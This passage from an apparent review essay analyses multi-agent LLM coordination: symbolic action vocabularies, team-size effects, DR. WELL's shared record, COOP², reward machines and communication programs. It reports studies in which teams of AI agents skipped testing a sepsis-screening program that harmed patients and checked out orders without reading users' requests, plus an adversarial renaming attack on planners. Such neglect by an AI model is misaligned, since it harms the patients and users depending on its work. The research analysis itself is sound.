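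GPT-5.4-mini teams with a leader also took fewer steps as they grew, down from 88 to 63, but their score per step rose from 0.45 to 2.18 and their shortfall in prerequisites fell from 0.57 to 0.25. The benefit of the extra agents seems to have outweighed the harm from the delay, though this is tentative because there were only five runs at each team size.

### The same vocabulary in every team

All of these agents used the same symbolic vocabulary, but in some settings the results still depended heavily on team size. A shared vocabulary is therefore not enough to keep a team stable when its size changes. This is only mild evidence against symbols, because the clearest cause was the delay while agents waited their turn to speak, and naming actions doesn't reduce that delay.

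Named actions could reduce the delay, because one plan covers many steps. If the models had chosen a basic move at every step, all six would have had to answer before any agent could take its next move. But *COOP²* has no comparison group without the symbolic vocabulary, so it cannot show what effect, if any, the vocabulary had.

The vocabulary does make a repair method possible. Before the agents act, COOP²-Repair sorts their plans by target and uses simple rules to estimate whether the plans for each target will bring enough agents, with the right tools, to the right place at the right time. If an estimate is below a threshold, the program opens a channel between the agents involved and tells them which requirement they are likely to miss. They can then call in others and change their plans. The program then leaves that target alone for a while so that the agents don't spend too much of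 the game in discussion.

If two agents plan to collect iron, a program can detect from their plans that a third agent is missing, which would be hard to detect from a list of UP and LEFT moves. The main evidence that the method works is one run with three GPT-5.4-mini agents under a leader. The agents kept gathering wood when they already had enough for tools. After the first repair they began making tools, and they later reached stone and coal. One run can't show how often this happens, or whether the benefit outweighs the time the extra messages take.

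### Block-pushing and its single scale

The other game in *COOP²* is a version of CUBE, the block-pushing world from the first section. In CUBE itself, increasing n changes the blocks and the grid as well as the number of agents. Yang and colleagues report that LLM agents completed heavier blocks as n increased. This may not mean that larger teams cooperate well, because a larger n also supplies heavier blocks and more agents to push them. It also brings longer distances and congestion, which make the task harder, so a flat score could result from two large effects that cancel out.

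The bundling is for convenience. Yang and colleagues explain that users can set the agents, grid and blocks separately. *COOP²* uses the same nine blocks for both team sizes, three each of weights 1, 2 and 3. Its results are too limited to support much of a conclusion. It gives scores for only two models, without standard deviations, and GPT-5.4 scored 1 in five of its six settings. In the other, with six agents under a leader, it scored 6.

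The agents had much more trouble with timing in block-pushing than in the crafting game, MA-Crafter. The average shortfall in timing ranged from 0.12 to 0.64, compared with at most 0.06 in MA-Crafter. One likely reason is that *COOP²* used only move, wait and push as symbolic actions for block-pushing. Without Rendezvous, the agents had to guess how many steps to wait for their partners. If that is right, which actions a vocabulary contains matters more than whether the agents have one. Adding Rendezvous to the same game would test this.

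### More agents with the same prompt

All of these experiments change something besides the number of agents. In *COOP²*, for instance, the chain prompt tells each agent its place among the speakers and how many speakers there are. The cleanest test of team size is in Riedl's (2025) *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*.

In Riedl's game, each agent proposes a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't see each other's guesses or know how many agents are playing, so the prompt can stay the same for every group size. The agents are prompt-driven policies as defined in the first section, since the number a model writes is its action.

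Riedl ran 7,150 games with GPT-4.1 and teams of 3 to 15. Each extra agent lowered the odds of success by about 8%. If three agents succeed 90% of the time, their odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are 9. The odds for six agents are then 9 × 0.92³ = 7.0, or about 88% success, and the odds for fifteen are 3.3, or 77%. The real decline may be less regular, because Riedl chose teams of ten for the main experiments after ten appeared to be the hardest size, whereas a steady decline would make fifteen the hardest.

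A fixed prompt works less well in larger teams here because the agents' individual adjustments add up to a larger change, not because the agents misunderstand the prompt. Suppose the total is 5 too low and every agent adds 1. Three agents leave it 2 too low, but ten leave it 5 too high and may then all subtract 1, which makes it 5 too low again. Larger human groups also find the game harder.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gives an even simpler example. Nine agents with identical prompts choose between service A, which can complete six jobs, and service B, which can complete two. A would be a good choice for an agent on its own, but if all nine choose it, they complete six jobs instead of the possible eight. If each agent instead picked A with a probability of 81%, both services would offer each agent the same chance, and the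 group would complete 7.29 jobs on average. A symbolic vocabulary wouldn't solve this, because the options already have clear names and the agents need a way to choose differently from each other.

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) varied both team size and the prompt. Groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents tried to agree on a number from 0 to 50, with no reason to prefer one number over another. The experiment used two small Qwen3 models. Groups of 4 reached a valid agreement in 46.6% of games, and groups of 16 in 33.3%. Most failures were timeouts after 50 rounds, so delay was again the main problem.

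Some prompts warned that malicious agents might be present, although there were none. Removing this warning raised the larger model's success rate from 59.1% to 75.4%. The change mattered about as much as quadrupling the group size, although the two effects aren't strictly comparable because the group-size figure averages over both models. Some extra caution in response to the warning is reasonable, since it gives the agents new information.

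Larger groups of agents can take much longer to agree. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) found that the number of exchanges before a group settled on a shared name grew almost as the square of the number of agents, for both GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. A group twice as large would therefore need about four times as many exchanges, or twice as many per agent.

Larger teams don't always do worse. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compared groups of three and five on a logic puzzle and found nearly equal final scores, 0.789 and 0.798. In *CollabSim* (2026), larger groups agreed less in a trading task, though GPT-5.5 stayed stable. They agreed more in an investment task, but because the agents had all learned to keep their money, not because they worked together better. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and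 colleagues, 2025) found that the effect of group size depends on the model and is nonlinear, so results for three and six agents don't reliably predict results for twelve.

### Work that no agent takes on

Larger teams can also fail because each agent leaves something important to the others. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders in a group often don't help. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues found it in teams of Claude models (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026).

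In the main task, agents write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program is supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program can do both on these data, so the agents have to choose a compromise. The researchers compared one coding agent with a team of a project manager and eight coders.

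The teams' programs caught fewer cases, by 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, about 35 for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Missing more cases also made treatment cheaper, so the teams made a different tradeoff between detection and cost, though probably not one that anyone chose deliberately. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's performance in a team is therefore hard to predict from its general ability.

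To find the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts. It recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Averaged over the models, the single agent's programs caught 24.1 percentage points more cases than the team's. Among runs with the same record on these three behaviours, the advantage was only 3.9 points, so the behaviours account for

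(24.1 − 3.9) ÷ 24.1 = 84%

of the gap. This figure may be too high. The model that read the transcripts already knew how each program had performed, which could have influenced what it recorded, although it had to support every positive finding with a quotation. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

The remedies also suggest that responsibility is a cause. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. A safety lead, a coder with authority to change any file, was much more effective, and the most reliable remedy combined a lead with a written safety specification. The specification alone helped less and didn't make agents test the program more often. Shared text can describe what the team wants, but someone still has to check the result, and the same is probably true of a shared vocabulary.

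This comparison changes the roles and instructions along with the number of agents. It shows what happens when a project manager divides up a task. A team of nine that divided the work differently might do better.

### Agents that work for different people

Srinivasan and colleagues' agents at least had the same goals. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), each agent works for a different person, and the agents share a limited resource. In one environment, agents for 4 to 16 researchers share a nightly computing budget that is too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent serving everyone achieved 64% of the best possible value, while a team of agents that could message each other achieved 30%.

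Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. Between teams of 4 and 16, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% with Claude Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The number of active agents fell from about 2.6 to 1.6 with Sonnet but rose slightly, from 3.3 to 4, with GPT-5.6 Sol. Teams of different sizes had different jobs and budgets, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of team size. Adding a leader who ranked jobs by value helped the Claude teams of four and eight outperform the single agent, but not the teams of sixteen.

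In another environment, agents arrange a shared food order or booking, and one user has a special request. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent often checked out without having read it. Paliskara and colleagues added a check in ordinary code that blocks checkout while messages are unread. When they reran games that had failed, Opus 5 teams met the request 73.1% of the time with the check and 45.5% without it. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62.3% and 30.3%.

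This check decides whether an action is allowed, which is one of the jobs of a controller as defined in the first section. The result is good evidence for that part of the symbolic design, because the models and tasks were the same with and without the check. It gives no evidence for the vocabulary, since "check out" was a named action in both cases.

Plain instructions worked just as well in a third environment, a fully booked clinic where agents seek urgent appointments for their patients. Three instructions, including one to book the patient before ending the call, raised Opus 5's success from 70.5% to 95.3%. A single agent handling all the patients without those instructions reached 84.3%. A symbolic action could have encoded the same knowledge, but this improvement didn't require one.

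Teams in the clinic also didn't always need messages. For four of the five models, teams without a message channel did at least as well as teams with one. With Opus 5, teams without the channel succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for teams with it. But with the shared computing budget, Opus 5 teams without a message channel achieved only 7% of the best possible value. One difference is that the clinic's agents could all read and write the same patient notes, so they could pass on information without interrupting each other.

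## A block-pushing team with a shared symbolic record: DR. WELL

The clinic's agents could coordinate without messages because they all read and wrote the same notes. DR. WELL, the system Nourzad and colleagues built to put their claim into practice, also gives its agents a shared record, but a symbolic one. It lists which blocks the team has tried to push, the plan and number of agents used in each attempt, and whether the attempt succeeded.

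### The claim in the paper's terms

Nourzad and colleagues raise the claim described in the first section, that raw LLM output makes a fragile policy, when discussing agents that have to cooperate without a central controller. They conclude that LLMs work better in this setting with structured representations, which "can provide stability and consistency", and they choose a shared vocabulary of concepts as the structure. Agents would then rely less on the prompt and coordinate by composing and exchanging symbols. The researchers cite earlier papers for both the fragility and the benefit of a vocabulary, and did not measure the fragility themselves.

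The paper's second argument for symbols is about timing rather than prompts. When agents coordinate move by move, a small timing error can spoil everything that follows, as when the two agents in the first section keep missing each other at a heavy block. Larger actions with built-in waiting avoid this problem, but better timing could improve a system a lot without making it any less sensitive to prompt wording.

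### A heavy block from proposal to push

The paper illustrates the system with three agents and a block of weight 2, called block 3. Every agent can see the whole board and knows who its teammates are, but can't see their plans.

Idle agents enter a "communication room", and the game pauses for everyone until they leave. They talk in two rounds, always in the same order. In the proposal round, each agent's model names a block and gives a reason in ordinary language. The model bases its choice on the current state of the board, the proposals of the agents before it, and a summary of the record for each block (average starting time, success rate, average duration and number of attempts). In the illustration, one agent proposes block 3 because its weight requires coordinated effort. Another proposes block 1 because it is light and in the way of block 2. The last also proposes block 3, because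 it is closer to the goal.

Before the next round, the program looks up a recommended team size for every block that an agent has proposed:

n̂(x) = arg max over n of p̂(success | n, x)

Here x is the block, n is the number of agents, and p̂ is the success rate of recorded attempts by n agents to deliver block x. The "arg max" is the n with the highest success rate. If pairs delivered block 3 in six of ten attempts (60%) and trios in two of five (40%), the recommended size is 2.

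In the commitment round, each agent uses its model to read the proposals and recommendations and commit to one block. Two agents commit to block 3 and one commits to block 1. The push for a block that needs k agents should go ahead only if at least k commit to it. Block 3 needs two agents, so it has just enough.

From here on the agents plan separately and don't talk. Each model first drafts a plan without looking at the record, which leaves room for new ideas. The draft is only a sequence of action names. The program then fetches the most successful recorded plans for that block, and the model uses them to revise the draft and fill in the arguments. It has five actions to choose from:

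| Action | Arguments | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| MoveToBlock | block, side | Go to that side of the block and line up |
| Rendezvous | block, side, count, timeout | Wait there until enough agents arrive or time runs out |
| Push | block, steps | Push for that many steps if lined up, otherwise stay idle |
| YieldFace | block, steps | Back away from the block |
| WaitAgents | count, timeout | Wait until enough agents are idle or time runs out |

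For block 3, both agents might write nearly the same plan as in the first section: MoveToBlock, then Rendezvous with a count of 2 and a timeout of 10 steps, then Push for 5 steps.

The program checks that the plan contains only admissible actions. A controller then checks the preconditions of each action in turn and carries it out, so the agent that arrives first waits for the other and both push together. The controller checks only preconditions, so the environment has to confirm whether the block has moved.

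If the second agent never comes, the controller marks the rendezvous as failed after ten steps and goes on to the next action in the plan, Push, which is useless for a lone agent at this block. The timeout prevents an endless wait, but the agent doesn't reconsider until its plan runs out. It then becomes idle, returns to the room and chooses again.

### Inside the record

The record is a graph with four layers. Each episode (one game) links to the tasks that the agents took on in it, and each task is a block. Tasks link to plan prototypes, which are sequences of action names without arguments, such as MoveToBlock → Rendezvous → Push. Each prototype links to its plan instances, the same sequences with the arguments filled in. An instance carries its outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the program adds these up to get success rates for prototypes and tasks. After every episode it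 joins the new material to the old:

Gₖ₊₁ = Gₖ ∪ ΔGₖ

Gₖ is the graph before the update and ΔGₖ is the part that the latest episode contributes.

The paper includes a real log from a game with two agents, covering 25 attempts on three blocks. The agents delivered block 2 in 6 of 11 attempts, block 1 in none of 9, and block 0 in none of 5. All the recorded plans for block 2 begin with moving to the left side and "waiting" for one agent, a condition that the agent meets by being there.

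| Rest of the plan | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Push 5 steps | 1 | 1 |
| Push 7 steps | 2 | 2 |
| Push 9 steps | 1 | 1 |
| Push 11 steps | 2 | 2 |
| Push 1 step | 4 | 0 |
| Push 1 step, then back away | 1 | 0 |

The successful plans and most of the failed ones contain the same three actions in the same order, and differ only in the number of steps spent pushing. Pushing for five steps or more always worked, and pushing for one step never did. An agent that reads this record can learn to push for longer, which is useful. But the lesson is only about the value of one argument, and a developer could have added it to the prompt in one sentence.

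For block 2 the program recommends a team of one, with a success rate of 100%. The average team sizes in the log imply that lone agents made five attempts and pairs made six. If all five lone attempts succeeded, pairs accounted for all five failures and succeeded only once. But those five failures were also the only attempts with a one-step push. Pairs may have failed because the team was too large or because their plans stopped pushing too early. The formula compares team sizes without holding the plan fixed, so it can't separate these two explanations. The advice was still sensible here, since one agent is strong enough to move block 2.

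The formula also ignores the number of attempts behind each success rate, so a team size that succeeded in its only attempt ranks above one that succeeded in nine of ten. With records as short as this one, chance could often produce such rankings, although a model that is also given the number of attempts might discount them.

### Ten episodes against a baseline

Nourzad and colleagues compared DR. WELL with a simpler set of LLM agents. The baseline agents read a symbolic description of the board and repeatedly write short plans, following a fixed prompt to work on the block closest to the goal. They don't negotiate, communicate, revise their plans or remember earlier games. According to the project page, both systems "start with identical symbolic actions".

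The baseline delivered some blocks reliably and repeatedly missed others, and its completion time hardly changed from episode to episode. It often left heavier or less accessible blocks undelivered. Its agents also tended to crowd around the same block, even when one agent would have been enough to move it.

After the early episodes, DR. WELL consistently delivered nearly all blocks. From about episode 5, the agents settled into a stable division of labour with little overlap, and the number of game steps they needed fell. In one example game, two agents had up to 150 steps and held five exchanges in the communication room. Agent 0's first plan failed while agent 1 was carrying out a longer one that succeeded. The agents sometimes worked on separate blocks and sometimes met at the same block to push it together.

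The results appear as charts, without a table of numbers or error estimates, so the direction of the difference is clear enough but its size is not. The paper also doesn't name the language model, so one can't judge how much of the difference another model would reproduce.

DR. WELL also took slightly more wall-clock time, because its agents negotiate and replan. The count of game steps doesn't include negotiation time, since the game pauses while agents negotiate. Each new commitment takes at least four model calls, to propose, commit, draft and revise, where the baseline needs one. Agents also propose and commit one at a time, so m idle agents need 2m turns, which is 4 turns for two agents and 12 for six. In the block-pushing game of *COOP²*, teams that spoke in a fixed order got through 28% fewer game steps with six agents than with three when they used GPT-5.4-mini, and 38% fewer with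 GPT-5.4. The overhead of DR. WELL may therefore no longer be slight in teams of more than two agents.

### Was the last episode complete?

The paper's summary of the results and the captions to its graphs give rather different impressions. The paper shows the graph after episodes 1, 5 and 10. One block was left unfinished in episode 1, the caption for episode 5 describes partial completion, and the caption for episode 10 "again reports incomplete delivery".

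These captions are consistent with the statement that the agents delivered nearly all blocks. An episode counts as incomplete if even one block remains, so a team can have a high completion rate in an incomplete episode. But the first episode also ended with just one block missing. If the snapshots come from the same run as the charts, the tenth episode left no fewer blocks undelivered than the first. The evidence for learning is therefore stronger for speed and division of labour than for delivering every block.

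If the baseline's agents succeeded and failed on the same blocks in every episode, and took nearly the same time, the board probably changed little between episodes. DR. WELL's agents would then have been practising on more or less one board. Getting faster on that board is useful, but it wouldn't support the claim that the agents generalise to new conditions.

### What could have caused the gain

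The vocabulary can't explain why DR. WELL beat the baseline, because both had it. Both designs are symbolic, but DR. WELL also has negotiation, commitments, a shared record and plan revision. The experiment doesn't include agents whose text is the action, which are one row of the comparison in the first section.

The two designs also had different instructions, which may explain some of the baseline's worst behaviour. If every agent sees the same board and is told to take the block nearest the goal, they will all go to the same block. One more sentence in the prompt telling each agent to take a different light block might have removed much of the crowding. The experiment didn't include a baseline with that instruction, so the gain from negotiation could be smaller than it looks.

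For CUBE, the game's environment, Yang and colleagues wrote a program without a language model that also goes for the block nearest the goal and uses the same kind of named actions. It delivered every block at the scales they tested, while LLM agents with the nearest-block rule in their prompt were inconsistent. In their poster, Yang and colleagues also report that GPT-4o came close to the program in small teams and GPT-4o-mini struggled. The program had an advantage because it assigned the agents centrally. Even so, the named actions were evidently good enough for the task, and the LLM agents' difficulty was in choosing and coordinating them.

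Removing DR. WELL's parts one at a time would show which of them matter. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) ran this kind of test in a different environment with two Google models, Gemini and Gemma. Removing communication reduced coordination most for both models. The effect of memory depended on the model, and Gemini, which used its notes more for planning, benefited more. The memory was a scratchpad rather than a shared graph, so the findings apply only loosely to DR. WELL, but they make negotiation a strong candidate for explaining much of its lead over the baseline.

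However, negotiation is a poor explanation for the improvement within DR. WELL, because the agents followed the same protocol in episode 1 as in episode 10. The design does not retrain the model either, so the main thing that changed was the record. The falling number of steps is therefore better evidence that the record helps than the comparison with the baseline is, though it is hard to say how much of the fall is luck without repeated runs and error estimates. The record may not have to be symbolic, since agents given the same success rates and past plans as ordinary notes might have improved just as much.

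### Wording and team size

Nourzad and colleagues report no experiments with reworded prompts, so their results can't show whether DR. WELL is less sensitive to phrasing than the baseline, or than an agent that outputs basic moves.

The DR. WELL paper also reports no experiment that varies the number of agents. Yet its conclusion states that DR. WELL completes more blocks than "heuristic or naive LLM baselines" and "scales more effectively with agent count". The results section has only one baseline, the LLM agents described above, and no heuristic. The CUBE experiments vary the team size for both a heuristic and naive LLM agents, and the LLM agents fell further behind as the team grew, but those experiments don't include DR. WELL. Since the heuristic delivered every block at the scales tested there, no system could have had a higher completion rate on those boards. The claim about agent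 count may turn out to be right, but it is still a prediction.

### What a controller can and cannot absorb

Without direct tests, the design itself gives some idea of how DR. WELL would react to a reworded prompt. Suppose the new wording changes what the model writes for block 3. How much harm this does depends on the kind of change:

| What the model writes | What the program does | Likely result |
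|---|---|---|
| An action that isn't in the vocabulary | Rejects it | No illegal move |
| Push before the agent has reached the block | Finds that the agent isn't lined up | Some lost steps |
| Rendezvous with 1 agent instead of 2 | Accepts it | The agent pushes too early and alone |
| Push for 1 step instead of 5 | Accepts it | The block stops short of the goal |
| A commitment to a less useful block | Accepts it if enough agents commit | The team works on the wrong thing |

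The controller handles the first two well, which are failures of form or order. In the other three, every action is admissible, so the controller could catch them only by evaluating which plan is good, which is the model's job.

These admissible mistakes seem common in the log. Of the 25 attempts, 19 failed even though their plans contained only legal actions. Five of the failures were the one-step pushes on block 2. The log doesn't record how many plans the program rejected beforehand, so we can't tell from it how much the check helped. The game's physics also allows other legal mistakes. An agent can push a block against a wall and be unable to get it back, because agents can't pull. It can also stand in the one cell that a teammate needs.

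Even the rule that enough agents must commit seems to have allowed two faulty attempts on block 0. Both used a plan that waits ten steps for a second agent, but their average logged team size was 1.0. Either a lone agent went to a block that needed two, or one agent was enough and the model's plan included an unnecessary wait. In both cases, the agent would have waited for a partner that hadn't committed.

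As the ALFWorld agents showed, a list of legal actions doesn't remove the dependence on wording. When one of the small models that Aissi and colleagues trained was given a prompt format it hadn't trained on, it went back and forth between two legal actions four times before moving on towards its goal. The names in a vocabulary are also words the model has to read. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) cut planning success by over 70% by giving actions, relations and objects misleading names. The tasks remained solvable, and the new names would not have affected a symbolic solver.

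Prompt wording can also affect DR. WELL at more points, because its model makes four decisions per plan while the baseline's makes one. If a rewording had a 5% chance of changing each decision, independently of the others, it would have about a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of changing at least one of the four. Each agent's reasons also become part of the next agent's prompt, so a change in one agent's phrasing can influence its teammates.

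But the extra decisions can also correct each other. An agent that drafts a one-step push may see in the record that such pushes fail and write five steps instead. A teammate may argue for a better block. The record could well make the system more stable than the baseline when prompts are reworded, at least for blocks it has delivered before. We can't tell from the design alone which effect is larger. A simple way to find out would be to run both systems with three or four paraphrases of their prompts.

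### Blocks and team sizes that are not in the record

The effects of changing the team or the board are easier to predict, because the record is organised by block identifier. The program has no recommendation for a block that has never been successfully delivered. The log has "optimal team size = UNKNOWN" for both block 0 and block 1.

An agent working on one block doesn't see what was learned from the others either. According to the paper's formal description, an agent that has committed to block 0 receives only the recorded plans for block 0, which all push one step at a time and all failed. It doesn't get the plans for block 2, which show that longer pushes work. The program still ranks block 0's plans by success rate, but when every rate is zero, the plans are tied, and a model may copy the top one only because it is listed first.

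A new team size causes a similar problem. The arg max covers only sizes the team has already tried. If two agents have built up the record and two more join, the recommendation for any known block stays 1, 2 or unknown until the team tries using three or four agents, even if four would do better.

Organising the record by weight instead of by identifier would help. The program would then estimate

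p̂(success | n, w)

where w is the weight of the block. Ten attempts on one block of weight 2 would tell the agents something about every other block of weight 2, including blocks they had never seen. In this game they hardly need to learn it at all, since the rules state that a block of weight w needs w agents, and the weight is part of what each agent observes. "Bring as many agents as the block weighs" applies to any board and any team. General knowledge of this sort is what one would expect a concept library to contain. DR. WELL's record is closer to a logbook.

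The five actions, by contrast, carry over. Rendezvous takes any number of agents, and MoveToBlock → Rendezvous → Push is a reasonable plan for any heavy block. With new blocks or a larger team, DR. WELL could still use these actions but would lose most of the benefit of its record. Its performance would probably fall back towards that of the first episodes and then recover. If it didn't fall back, that would be much better evidence for the claim than the published results.

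### Planned extensions and follow-up work

Nourzad and colleagues propose future work on agents that see only part of the board and can reason about intermediate goals, interrupt each other, renegotiate when a plan fails, and talk while carrying out a task. They also want the symbolic model to represent uncertain outcomes. They do not propose rewording the prompts or changing the team size.

*COOP²*, by some of the same researchers, takes up the ideas about interruption in a simplified version of the same environment. A message can reach an agent in the middle of a plan, and the agent's model then decides whether to resume the plan or write a new one. This addresses a weakness of DR. WELL, where an agent whose partner doesn't arrive has to finish a useless plan before doing anything else. *COOP²* also varies the team size, but none of its ways of organising a team uses DR. WELL's two-round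 negotiation with a record carried over from earlier games. The DR. WELL code is public and the number of agents in CUBE is a setting, so testing DR. WELL's method at different team sizes would mostly require more model calls.

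## Reward machines and communication programs: the earlier work cited for the claim

In the DR. WELL paper, Nourzad and colleagues cite three earlier papers for their two-part claim. They cite *Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams*, by Shah, Lauffer and colleagues (2025), for the claim that prompt-driven policies are fragile. They cite *Neurosymbolic Transformers for Multi-Agent Communication*, by Inala, Yang and colleagues (2020), and *Symbolic Learning Enables Self-Evolving Agents*, by Zhou, Ou and colleagues (2024), for the claim that a shared vocabulary improves generalisation.

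None of these three papers tests the claim that Nourzad and colleagues cite it for. The first contains no language model, and none of them trains a team at one size and tests it at another. They do show other benefits of symbols, and the one by Inala and colleagues has a clear example of a rule that runs with any number of agents.

### A task written as a small machine

Shah and colleagues want teams of agents to learn faster. When a team receives one shared reward, an agent can't tell whether it contributed. In their main example, three robots must repair two communication stations. Two of them must first meet at headquarters, which then sends out a signal, and the robots then visit the red and yellow stations in either order. If robots 1 and 2 do all the work, robot 3 gets the same reward without moving, so it learns to stand still.

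Their remedy is to split the task into parts and reward each robot for its own part. To do this they write the task as a reward machine, which has a set of states (the stages of the task), a set of events, a rule that gives the next state for a state and an event, and one or more goal states. It pays 1 when the task reaches a goal state and 0 otherwise. A labelling function, supplied in advance, reports which events are happening in the environment, so it does the grounding. Leaving out the events for each robot's arrival at headquarters, the repair task looks like this:

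| State | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Signal | Signal sent |
| Signal sent | Red visited | Only red done |
| Signal sent | Yellow visited | Only yellow done |
| Only red done | Yellow visited | Finished |
| Only yellow done | Red visited | Finished |

The splitting method comes from *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Neary, Xu and colleagues (2021). Each agent gets a subset of the events, and any two states connected by an event outside that subset merge into one. For a robot whose events are "signal" and "red visited", the state "signal sent" merges with "only yellow done", and "only red done" merges with "finished". The resulting machine has three states, and the robot's task is to wait for the signal and then visit the red station. An event that several agents share, such as the signal, must count for all of them at once or for none.

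A careless choice of events can lose part of the task, so Neary and colleagues give a test. They run the small machines side by side and check that the combination is equivalent to the original. If it is, the team finishes the task exactly when every agent finishes its part. Let Vᵢ be the probability that agent i's part gets done and V the probability that the team succeeds. Then for N agents

max(0, V₁ + … + V_N − (N − 1)) ≤ V ≤ the smallest Vᵢ

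If each agent completes its part 95% of the time, a team of three succeeds between 85% and 95% of the time. For a team of ten, the lower limit is only 50%. So the formal guarantee weakens as the team grows, even if each agent remains equally reliable.

### Choosing a split during training

A valid split of a task can still work badly. In the repair task, for example, both stations lie in a hazardous area that only one robot may enter at a time, and the robots don't know this beforehand. Neary and colleagues left the choice of split to a human designer, while Shah and colleagues' method, LOTaD, chooses the split as the robots learn.

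LOTaD first generates valid splits and scores them without looking at the environment. A split scores well if agents have few events each and if the events are evenly divided, with weights of 2 and 0.5. The ten best become candidates. At the start of each training episode, LOTaD picks one of them with an upper confidence bound, a rule for choosing between options whose value is still uncertain. In a common form,

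priority = estimated value + β × √(ln N ÷ n)

where N is the number of episodes so far and n the number that used this split. Shah and colleagues set β to 0.5. After 100 episodes, a split that the team has tried 64 times gets a bonus of 0.13, and one it has tried four times gets 0.54. The neglected split therefore gets another chance unless it looks clearly worse. The estimated value comes from the rewards agents earned on their parts of that split. The formula for it can give recent episodes more weight, which makes sense because the robots keep improving, but the published settings weight all episodes equally.

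Meanwhile a single neural network, copied to every robot, learns to act. Its inputs are the robot's observation, the split in use, the state of the robot's own small machine and the state of the whole task. The robots also get a small reward when the team finishes. Without the whole-task state and the team reward, a robot that has finished at the yellow station has no reason to leave the hazardous area, and it blocks the robot that needs to reach the red station.

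Shah and colleagues tested LOTaD in five environments:

| Environment | Agents | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs | 3 | Meet at headquarters, then visit both stations |
| Cooperative Buttons | 3 | Press buttons that open the way to a goal |
| Four-Buttons | 2 | Press four buttons, yellow before red |
| Cramped-Corridor | 2 | Cook and deliver soup where only one agent fits at the pot |
| Asymmetric-Advantages | 2 | Cook and deliver soup from separate rooms |

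The paper compares LOTaD with two baselines. ATAD chooses the split with the highest initial score before training and keeps it, breaking ties arbitrarily. Monolithic gives every agent the whole task. Averaged over five runs, LOTaD did better than both in all five environments, and Monolithic did worst. The training curves somewhat overstate LOTaD's performance because they show the best of its ten splits at each point, and the best of ten noisy scores is partly luck.

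Removing the state of the whole task from the network's input made LOTaD largely unable to complete Repairs and made learning slower and less stable in Cramped-Corridor. It made no significant difference in the other three environments, where agents don't obstruct each other. In Four-Buttons, learning was harder with very small or very large sets of candidates.

All the agents in this comparison had a reward machine, including the Monolithic ones, so the results show the benefit of splitting a task, not of writing it in symbols. The experiments by Neary and colleagues come closer to testing whether symbols help, because two of their baselines learned without reward machines. When ten agents had to meet and then go to separate goals, those baselines failed to learn the task in the time allowed, while agents with reward machines learned it quickly. With only two agents, one of the baselines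 did slightly better than the agents with reward machines.

None of this bears on prompts, because the policy in LOTaD is an ordinary neural network that takes numerical codes as input, so there is no wording to change. The network is trained with the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO. The number of agents in each environment is also fixed. The design would be awkward to extend to more agents because some events refer to a particular robot ("robot 2 is at headquarters"). Adding a fourth robot would require new events, new splits and probably a newly trained network.

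### "Pick the nearest agent within this angle"

Inala and colleagues studied groups of agents that move to their goals without colliding. An agent can see roughly where the others are but not where they are going, so it has to ask. If everyone asks everyone, the number of messages soon becomes impractical. The researchers therefore looked for short programs that decide whom to ask. For two groups travelling in opposite directions, their method found these two rules:

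- argmax(map(−distance, filter(angle ≥ −1.85, agents)))
- random(filter(distance ≥ 3.41, agents))

The first rule is easiest to read from the inside out. "Filter" keeps the agents that meet a condition, "map" scores each of them as minus its distance, and "argmax" picks the one with the highest score, which is the nearest. Angles run from −3.14 to 3.14 radians, so the condition rules out about a fifth of all directions. The second rule picks a random agent at least 3.41 units away, which in this layout is a member of the other group.

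Here are invented positions for ten other agents, as one agent sees them:

| Agent | Angle | Distance | Score after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.0 | removed |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 4.0 | −4.0 |
| 4 | −3.0 | 0.8 | removed |
| 5 | 2.9 | 3.1 | −3.1 |
| 6 | −1.0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 5.2 | −5.2 |
| 8 | −2.0 | 1.2 | removed |
| 9 | 1.8 | 2.6 | −2.6 |
| 10 | −0.4 | 3.6 | −3.6 |

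If only agents 1 to 3 are present, the filter leaves two scores, and the first rule picks agent 2 while the second picks agent 3. With all ten agents, the filter leaves seven scores, and the first rule picks agent 6 while the second picks agent 3, 7 or 10. The program is the same in both cases because it doesn't refer to the number of agents.

That doesn't guarantee good choices at every size, because the number 3.41 suits one layout. If a larger group spread out more, some members of an agent's own group might be that far away, and the second rule would sometimes lead the agent to ask the wrong group.

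### Neural networks can do this too

The program only decides whom to ask. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind LLMs, then chooses the agent's movement. It uses attention, which gives every other agent a score s and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

weight of agent j = e^(sⱼ) ÷ (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_N))

The network then adds up the agents' messages, each multiplied by its weight. The sum can have any number of terms, so attention also works with any number of agents. This property comes from operating on a set, which both programs and networks can do. A symbolic representation alone doesn't provide it. Inala and colleagues also tried a decision tree, which is just as symbolic but has no list operations, and it did poorly at limiting communication in every task.

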